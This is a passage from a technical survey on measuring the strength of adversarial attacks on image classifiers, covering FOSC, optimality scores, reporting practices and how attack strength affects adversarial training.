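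If an attack resembles the reference but is weak, the size of the reference's change in prediction helps to explain why. If the reference is strong, as it is in the comparison with A, the few differences between the two attacks must matter a great deal, either because the gradient is large where they differ or because the loss is curved. If the reference is also weak, the model may be robust at that input, or gradient masking may be weakening both attacks. An attack that doesn't use gradients can help to distinguish robustness from masking.

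These readings apply to individual inputs, and averages can hide them. Suppose two attacks on 100 images both have an average cosine of 0.5 and an average shift of 0.4. The first has a cosine of 1 and a shift of 0.8 on half of the images, and zero for both on the rest, so it succeeds only where it matches the reference. The second has a cosine of 1 and no shift on half of the images, and a cosine of 0 and a shift of 0.8 on the rest. It succeeds only where it departs from the reference, which suggests that the reference fails on the other half. A plot of shift against cosine, with one point per image, would distinguish the two attacks.

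### An order of work

It makes sense to check the budget first, because an attack that exceeds it has an unfair advantage. The check should measure the finished examples as well as the attack's settings, since a coding mistake could let some perturbations exceed the limit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports the L∞ size of the perturbations in its stored adversarial images. The largest was exactly 8/255 in every group of results, and the averages were just below that, so the attack stayed within the budget and used nearly all of it. The paper also compares how visible these perturbations are with how visible the changes from ordinary image processing are. The average LPIPS distance was 0.067, against 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper therefore describes the perturbation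 as small but not invisible.

The next step is to measure the prediction shift and the errors that the attack causes, and to do the same for random noise and a second attack. These results show whether the attack is strong. The resemblance tests come last because they mainly help explain the result.

Suppose the reference attack stops halfway, moving each input by only 0.1. The margin falls to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52, so the half-sized attack is weaker than C and causes no error. Its cosine is still 1, so the direction can't be the problem. Its distance from the clean input is 1.0 instead of 2.0, which is only half its budget.

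If an attack uses the whole budget and has a high cosine but is still weak, the next quantity to calculate is the predicted gain, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. A small or negative value means the attack is wrong where the gradient is large. If the predicted gain is large but the loss barely rises, the linear approximation has failed, and the gradient at the clean input doesn't reliably predict that attack's effect.

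The same calculation is possible for the margin. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, estimate the lowest margin that an attack can reach within the budget as

$$m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin on the clean input. They use this to find images that are probably easy to attack. In the ten-input example it gives 2 − 3.8 = −1.8, exactly what the reference achieves, because the model is linear. On a deep network, a large difference between the estimate and the margin an attack actually reaches is a warning that the cosine at the clean input may not mean much.

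### Measuring convergence without a reference

A reference attack isn't always available, and a poor one is misleading. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a score that doesn't need one. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much more the loss could rise if the attack continued from its finished example to the best point in the box. Let $g$ now be the gradient of the true label's loss at the finished example $x_{\text{adv}}$, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation. Then

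$$\text{FOSC} = \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_i g_i\,(x'_i - x_{\text{adv},i})$$

One can work this out by imagining that the attack first returns to the clean input and then goes to the best point:

1. Returning to the clean input undoes the perturbation, which costs $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$.
2. The best move from the clean input changes every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of $g_i$, which gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.
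3. The difference is the gain that remains:

$$\text{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

The FOSC is never negative, and it is zero if every coordinate either has reached the correct limit or has a gradient of zero. The loss gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by one minus the probability of the true label. For attack C, its entries have magnitudes of 5.5 at the most sensitive input and 0.55 at the others. The best possible move would gain 2.09 and C's perturbation gains 1.21, so the FOSC is the difference, 0.88.

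Writing $s_i$ for the sign of $g_i$, the formula becomes

$$\text{FOSC} = \sum_i |g_i|\,(\varepsilon - s_i\delta_i)$$

If an attack has moved every coordinate by the full budget, FOSC equals $2\varepsilon$ times the total gradient magnitude at the coordinates that moved in the wrong direction. It is therefore a magnitude-weighted agreement test, but it compares the perturbation with the gradient at the end of the attack instead of comparing two attacks. Calculating it still requires the true label.

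To test whether FOSC is related to strength, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and attacked the test images with ten-step PGD. They sorted the adversarial examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC increased, accuracy rose and average loss fell roughly linearly, so the examples with the lowest FOSC were the strongest.

Wang and colleagues also followed 20 randomly chosen images through the attack. FOSC fell steadily towards zero as PGD took more steps, while the loss levelled off at very different values from image to image. They concluded that FOSC measures strength more consistently than loss does. But the differences in loss are real differences in strength, and FOSC is better described as a measure of whether the search has finished. PGD can converge fully on an image where even the highest loss in the box is low, and FOSC will then be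 zero although the attack has done little harm.

*DAC-LoRA* (2025), which uses FOSC to control the difficulty of adversarial examples, repeats the claim that a lower score indicates a stronger example. That is a reasonable rule for successive steps of PGD on the same image, but it fails for the attacks in the ten-input example:

| Example | Probability of true label | Best possible gain, $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ | Gain from the perturbation, $\sum g_i\delta_i$ | FOSC | FOSC divided by best possible gain |
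|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Reference | 0.14 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 1.71 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 2.09 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Attack A is the weakest of the three but has the lowest FOSC. The model is confident and right at A's example, which makes the whole gradient, and therefore FOSC, small. Dividing FOSC by the best possible gain removes the effect of the gradient's size and ranks the attacks correctly. The result lies between 0 and 2. For an attack that moves every coordinate by the full budget, it equals $2(1-W)$, where $W$ is the share of the gradient's magnitude at coordinates where the perturbation has the right sign.

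The same problem becomes extreme when the gradient vanishes. If we multiply all the model's scores by ten, the FOSC of the clean input falls from 0.45 to about 0.00000008. That looks like almost perfect convergence, but the attack hasn't started, and the reference's perturbation would still cause the same error. When Croce and Hein attacked one model with cross-entropy, the gradient rounded to exactly zero at almost every coordinate. In such cases, FOSC is zero or nearly zero wherever the attack stops.

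A low FOSC therefore needs a check that the gradient isn't zero, such as the one Pintor and colleagues run before an attack. The divided version is undefined at a zero gradient, so the problem is at least visible. But it can also be high at a real peak inside the box, where the few remaining gradient entries are tiny and mostly noise, so it's best to report the size of the gradient as well.

Gradient masking can also raise FOSC. In the unstable networks that Li and colleagues studied, the gradients were nonzero but changed direction so much that PGD couldn't converge. A high score means that the attack has more to gain, at least by a linear estimate, but more steps may not be enough to achieve it.

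Another flaw in Wang and colleagues' formula is that it takes the maximum over every point within $\varepsilon$ of the clean input, including points with impossible pixel values. If the gradient at a black MNIST pixel is negative, the pixel adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to FOSC even though it can't get any darker, so a fully converged attack can score well above zero. This is easy to fix by taking the maximum only over values each pixel can have.

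### Scores that combine harm and distance

Some researchers combine the change in a model's output with the size of the perturbation to get a single number. The adversarial gain of Henderson and colleagues is the ratio

$$\frac{D_{\text{out}}(f(x), f(x_{\text{adv}}))}{D_{\text{in}}(x, x_{\text{adv}})}$$

where $f$ is the model's output and the two distances can be whatever suits the task. They intended it mainly for text, where people often can't say in advance which small edits should leave the right answer unchanged.

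Henderson and colleagues calculated the same ratio for pairs of real inputs to decide what counts as a high gain. For a classifier of film reviews, they measured the input change by the distance between sentence embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. The average gain was 0.85 for real pairs and 13.75 for attacked reviews. The review with the added words "cram cheesy", which arguably did become less positive, had a gain of only 1.34. This low gain is a useful sign that the change in prediction may have been reasonable.

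The ratio becomes unstable when the input distance is close to zero. Adding the words "fiorentino brio" to another review changed the model's prediction from 98% negative to 98% positive, but the embedding distance came out as zero, so the gain was infinite. Henderson and colleagues added a small constant to the denominator before averaging, but gains that would have been infinite are still very large. The confidence interval for the average of 13.75 ran from −1.93 to 25.32, although no individual gain can be negative. When they measured distance by the number of changed words instead, the average gains were 0.121 for attacked reviews and 0.008 for real pairs, with narrow intervals.

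Dividing by distance also penalises attacks for using a larger budget. In the ten-input example, the reference shifts the prediction by 0.74 at a budget of 0.2, or 3.7 per unit of distance. At a budget of 0.4, it lowers the true label's probability to 0.004, but the shift per unit falls to 2.2 because little probability was left to remove. Adversarial gain is therefore a better measure of a model's sensitivity than of an attack's strength within a fixed budget.

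The optimality score in AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, avoids dividing by each perturbation's size. It compares the area under an attack's accuracy curve with the area for the composite of all the tested attacks:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area}_{\text{composite}}}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest budget at which the composite fools the model on every input. Both areas stop at that budget.

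Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known successful perturbations are 0.1 and 0.3. An attack under evaluation needs 0.2 and 0.3 on the same images. The areas are the average distances, which are 0.20 for the composite of smallest known perturbations and 0.25 for the attack. Since $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.3, the attack's optimality is (0.3 − 0.25)/(0.3 − 0.20) = 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

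If we add a third image on which both need a perturbation of 3, the same attack scores 98%. It does no better on the first two images, but $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is now ten times larger, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 hardly matters. A single very robust image can therefore make every attack look close to optimal. Optimality scores are useful for ranking attacks on the same model and images, but comparing scores across models is risky.

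The composite also depends on which attacks are in the pool, so a score of 100% means only that no other attack tested did better. A better attack may still exist. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, similarly complain that AutoAttack by itself gives no way to tell whether high accuracy comes from a strong defence or a weak attack. They used optimality to choose combinations of attacks, repeatedly adding the attack, or the extra queries for an attack, that raised the score most per query.

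The combinations were then tested on 13 defences that hadn't been used to choose them. With 4,000 queries per input, they matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 under L2, but on only 8 under L1. With 12,000 queries, they did so on all 13 under L1. A combination chosen this way would make a better reference than plain PGD, though it would be too slow for many purposes.

### What to report

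A fair comparison uses the same model, clean inputs, norm, budget and amount of computation for every attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists mismatched models, unchecked reimplementations and unequal computation as recurring faults in published evaluations. AttackBench allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per input and kept the best example found during the run.

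An attack's name doesn't fully describe it. On ImageNet under L∞, AttackBench reports an optimality of 97% for one library's version of Auto-PGD but 39% for the original code. The library used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. A report should therefore give the loss, number of steps, step size, number of restarts and software library.

Evaluations should report the distribution over inputs as well as the average. A histogram of shifts and a plot of shift against resemblance would often be enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, also recommends choosing the best attack separately for each input. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack but zero when the attacker can choose between them for each image.

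Jung and Szyller argue that averages hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. They relabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones near the decision boundary, and trained a robust model on the altered data. Perturbations of up to 8/255 made the model predict the original label for 91% of the images whose wrong label it had learned, while a conventional attack succeeded on 37% of ordinary images.

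The gap probably exaggerates how much ordinary averages hide. The model had to memorise a wrong label for each of these images, and pushing it back towards the right answer may be easier than causing a new mistake. But the result is a good reason to look at the most vulnerable inputs separately.

The number of times the researchers trained the model also matters. Accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across Li and colleagues' regular TRADES runs, but 3.4 points across the unstable runs. Testing more images on one trained network wouldn't reveal this variation. The averaged quality curves in *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* don't show how much the comparison would change with another random seed.

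*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports several seeds for each training method and compares the methods with a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the results. This test needs more than a few runs, because with three seeds per method the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The minimum falls to 0.03 with four seeds and 0.008 with five.

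Random noise takes the least computation of any baseline and can expose serious mistakes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input and checking that they succeed less often than the white-box attack. Researchers should also report the average shift from noise, because the best of many draws is much harder to beat when there are few coordinates. The ten-input example has only 1,024 possible sign patterns, so 10,000 random draws would almost certainly include the reference attack.

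The second attack should also differ enough from the first. The guide warns that PGD and the basic iterative method are nearly the same. It also recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate doesn't rise.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows how these simple comparisons can reveal problems in the evaluation of a defence called SABRE. In the original evaluation, the model was more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, a familiar warning sign. The evaluation included several nearly identical attacks but no random noise or gradient-free attacks. It also reported 30% accuracy for a rival defence, PGD training, at a budget of 0.3, when the correct figure was above 90%.

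## Whether stronger examples make training work better

In *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels*, Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of adversarial examples because they wanted to train robust models on them. Training with the existing complementary losses mostly failed, and they proposed that this was because the examples were poor and the training itself was unstable. Their results suggest that the instability mattered at least as much as the quality of the examples.

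### Training without true labels

The table shows accuracy on Kuzushiji. LOG is one of the five losses that define the same attack.

| Training method | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 90.0% | 70.6% |
| LOG | 26.9% | 18.8% |
| LOG with a rising budget | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| LOG with predicted labels | 53.1% | 39.7% |
| LOG with both | 85.9% | 68.8% |
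| Two-stage baseline | 82.9% | 64.6% |

In the rising-budget schedule, the model trains on clean images for ten epochs. The budget then grows from 0 to 0.3 over 50 epochs and stays at 0.3 for the last 40. The two-stage baseline trains a network on clean images with complementary labels, then uses that network's predictions as labels for ordinary adversarial training of a second network.

The rising budget alone closes nearly nine tenths of the gap to true labels under PGD. The attack still maximises LOG and ends at the same budget, so weak examples can't have been the whole cause of the failure. The other six losses also improved. Average accuracy for the seven losses was between 10% and 33% without the rising budget and between 74% and 83% with it.

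However, the rising budget probably improves the examples too, because the model can become accurate before the attacks get strong. In the earlier ten-class example, the complementary gradient was much closer to the ordinary one when the model was confident and right.

To study the instability, Zhou and colleagues compared the weight gradients of the individual images in each batch. With LOG, the directions varied almost as much as possible, so the gradients mostly cancelled out. Chance also strongly influenced the results. Two of the seven losses, FORWARD and SCL_NL, differ only by a constant and had the same learning rate, which makes them the same training procedure. Yet their average accuracies under PGD on MNIST were 93.8% and 87.1%.

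The result for predicted labels alone is even less stable, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points over three runs. The average and standard deviation are consistent with two runs at about 75% and one stuck at the chance level of 10%.

The results on CIFAR-10 were different. Accuracy under PGD was 47.4% with true labels, 11.0% with LOG, 43.3% with both additions and 42.5% for the two-stage baseline. The rising budget alone helped only a little, and Zhou and colleagues found predicted labels crucial. They suggest this is because CIFAR-10 is difficult, and the model needs more information than the complementary labels provide.

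This doesn't prove that better examples caused the improvement on CIFAR-10, because the predicted labels are used in both the attack and the training loss. The model may have improved because the training labels were better. A cleaner experiment would use predicted labels only in the attack in one run and only in the training loss in another.

### The case for the strongest attack

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* recommends training a large enough network against the strongest possible attack. Its argument comes from the min-max problem, in which training minimizes the loss at the worst allowed perturbation. If that loss is low, no allowed perturbation can fool the model. A weaker attack may miss harmful perturbations, so the model never trains on them. This happened to the FGSM-trained networks that PGD fooled on every image.

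Danskin's theorem also gives a mathematical reason to train on strong examples. If the loss is smooth enough, the weight gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

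Some newer evidence also favours strong attacks. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) studies a CIFAR-10 network that learns from a robust teacher. When training used more PGD steps or a larger budget, more of the network's adversarial examples transferred, and this transfer rate rose in line with the network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

But Mądry and colleagues also found that strong attacks can stop a small network from learning at all. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters. Small networks like this could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. This probably also happened in several of the failed Kuzushiji runs, where accuracy was exactly 10.00% on both clean and attacked images.

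Danskin's theorem concerns only a single small step from the current weights, and many such steps can still lead to a useless model.

### Weaker attacks first

Wang and colleagues argue that the strongest examples should be used late in training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against 20-step PGD with step sizes from the full budget down to an eighth of it. Step sizes of a half or a quarter of the budget gave the most robust networks. In the last epoch, the examples used to train these networks had lower FOSC values than the examples used to train the others, although the losses were almost the same.

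FOSC was therefore a better indicator of the final model's robustness than loss, but low FOSC may not have caused that robustness. FOSC shrinks as the input gradient shrinks, and robust models tend to have smaller input gradients, so the robustness could have produced the low scores.

Wang and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing because it changed the training. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust. PGD also converged better late in training, with more than 35% of examples below a FOSC of 0.1, up from less than 30%. They conjecture that very hard examples early on make it harder for the network to learn features, or make it learn overly complex ones too soon.

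*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also uses FGSM before PGD, but for a different reason. Early in training, any attack fools the model, so a strong attack is no more useful than a weak one. On this view, using strong attacks early wastes time but does not harm training.

Wang and colleagues then turned the idea into a schedule. At epoch $t$, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC is no higher than

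$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t\, c_{\max}}{T'},\; 0\right)$$

The threshold starts at $c_{\max}$ and reaches zero at epoch $T'$. On CIFAR-10, $c_{\max}$ was 0.5 and $T'$ was 100, so the threshold was 0.25 at epoch 50. In the last 20 epochs it was zero, and PGD could use all ten steps.

The schedule has the same weakness as FOSC, which can be close to zero at the start of an attack if the model is very confident. PGD may then stop after its first step in almost every epoch, so inputs that the model classifies very confidently can get the weakest attacks. Robust models are seldom that confident, though.

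On an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, the schedule raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4%, and clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%. Curriculum adversarial training, a 2018 method by Cai and colleagues that increases the number of PGD steps over time, reached 40.1% under the same attack. Wang and colleagues object that more steps don't always make a stronger example, because PGD can overshoot.

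### Stopping once the model is wrong

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, go further and use milder examples throughout training. In their method, friendly adversarial training, PGD stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. If the model never misclassifies the image, PGD runs all its steps as usual.

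Their reason is that full PGD can push an example deep into the region of another class, so the model then has to fit mixed-together examples of different classes. Stopping early leaves the example near the decision boundary. As the model becomes more robust, PGD also needs more steps to fool it, so the attack gets stronger without a schedule.

These examples would get mixed results on the three tests. They start in the same direction as ordinary PGD, so the cosine at the clean input is 1, but they end farther from the reference example and usually shift the prediction less. In the ten-input example, an attack that stopped just past the boundary would leave the true label's probability at almost 0.50, compared with 0.14 for the reference.

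Training on these examples still produced good models. The table shows results for a large CIFAR-10 network, tested at a budget of 8/255. The C&W attack uses PGD to maximise Carlini and Wagner's margin-like loss.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum (more steps over time) | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
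| FOSC schedule | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, budget 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, budget 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

At the usual budget, friendly training matches the robustness of ordinary PGD training and has higher clean accuracy. Its most robust version uses twice that budget, so it combines a milder method with a larger budget. In a separate experiment on a smaller network, ordinary PGD training failed at budgets above about 15/255, while friendly training still worked.

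There is good reason to suspect that training on the milder examples reduces robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) also tested stopping PGD early during training. Clean accuracy improved and accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed about the same, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell. The table has no AutoAttack results, so the apparent robustness of friendly training may be partly due to weak tests.

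In the same paper, raising the budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs had little effect in ordinary adversarial training. That fits the Kuzushiji results if a rising budget mainly helps when training would otherwise fail.

### Fine-tuning a model that isn't robust

Adapting a pretrained model is a good test of this idea, because the model may or may not already be robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed perturbation budget with a rising one over 50 epochs. The rising budget was zero for the first 12 epochs, grew steadily until epoch 37, and then stayed at its maximum.

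At a budget of 8/255, the rising budget gave higher accuracy under attack than the fixed budget in 28 of 30 combinations of model and data set. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher accuracy in 9 of the 30. The table shows results at 4/255 for Swin, an image transformer. The Aircraft data set contains 100 similar-looking types of aircraft, and Caltech contains a wide variety of objects.

| Pretrained model | Data set | Fixed budget: clean | Fixed budget: attacked | Rising budget: clean | Rising budget: attacked |
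|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary | Caltech | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| Already robust | Aircraft | 74.0% | 56.5% | 77.2% | 49.9% |

With a fixed budget, the ordinary model barely learns to tell the aircraft apart. The already robust model can learn under the full attack from the start, and a rising budget makes it less robust than a fixed one does. On the easier Caltech images, the ordinary model can also learn this way, and the choice of budget hardly affects its robustness.

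The increase also has to be gradual. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from clean images to the full budget, accuracy usually collapsed and didn't recover. The lack of a gradual increase may also explain why the Kuzushiji run with predicted labels failed.

*DAC-LoRA* applies the FOSC schedule to CLIP. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, using four images per class. On Oxford Pets, training against a fixed PGD attack gave 4.8% accuracy on clean images and 3.2% under attack. Training with the schedule gave 82.0% and 44.5%. On Caltech101, where accuracy didn't collapse with the fixed attack, the schedule still raised accuracy under attack from 61.0% to 72.9%.

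These gains may not all come from the schedule. The scheduled model trained with a budget of only 2/255, and the paper doesn't give the budget for the fixed attack. It also reports the test budget inconsistently. The description of the main comparison gives 8/255, but another table lists the same results under 2/255 and shows an accuracy of just 27.5% on Oxford Pets at 8/255. The paper calls the work a proof of concept, which seems right.

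For language models that also take images, *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that training on excessively hard adversarial examples can do harm, and that a selection of balanced difficulty works better than using every example.

The two positions are largely compatible. The schedules of Zhou, Wang, Ngnawé and their colleagues all end at full strength, so they differ from Mądry and colleagues' approach mainly in how training begins. Starting at full strength seems best if the model can already learn from such examples, and increasing the strength gradually seems best if it can't. Friendly training departs further from the usual advice because it stops the attack early throughout training, and the AutoAttack results are evidence against doing so.

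### Matching strength to the image

A schedule based only on the epoch treats all images alike, although the model may handle some much better than others. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped the images in each CIFAR-10 batch by the model's confidence in the true label. They then changed the perturbation budget for one group at a time and kept the others at 8/255. All training used one-step attacks.

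Halving the budget for the least confident 1/32 of images raised clean accuracy by 1.06 percentage points, and accuracy under PGD and C&W by 0.47 and 0.41 points. The gains in robustness are small enough that chance could explain them. Larger budgets had a clearer effect. Doubling the budget for low-confidence images made a sudden collapse of robustness more likely, but doubling it for high-confidence images did not.

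Their full method therefore uses budgets of up to 12/255 for images with confident predictions and as little as 4/255 for images with uncertain ones. This is almost the reverse of what the FOSC schedule does with very confident predictions. The method reached 59.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.4% for TDAT, an earlier one-step method. It also changes the training labels and adds a penalty to the loss, so the gain can't be attributed to the budgets alone.

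*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why uncertain images harm training. They compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images at perturbation budgets from 0 to 8/255. As the budget grew, the model's error rose sharply on the hard images but hardly changed on the easy ones. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to fit the hard images, and its accuracy on attacked test images started to fall rapidly.

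Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising the hard images instead of learning anything general from them. In support of this view, removing hard images from the training set improved robustness. Because it is difficult to choose how many to remove, they keep every image and soften its label in proportion to its difficulty, to discourage memorisation. This leaves the attack at full strength and changes only how strongly the model is trained to fit the resulting examples.
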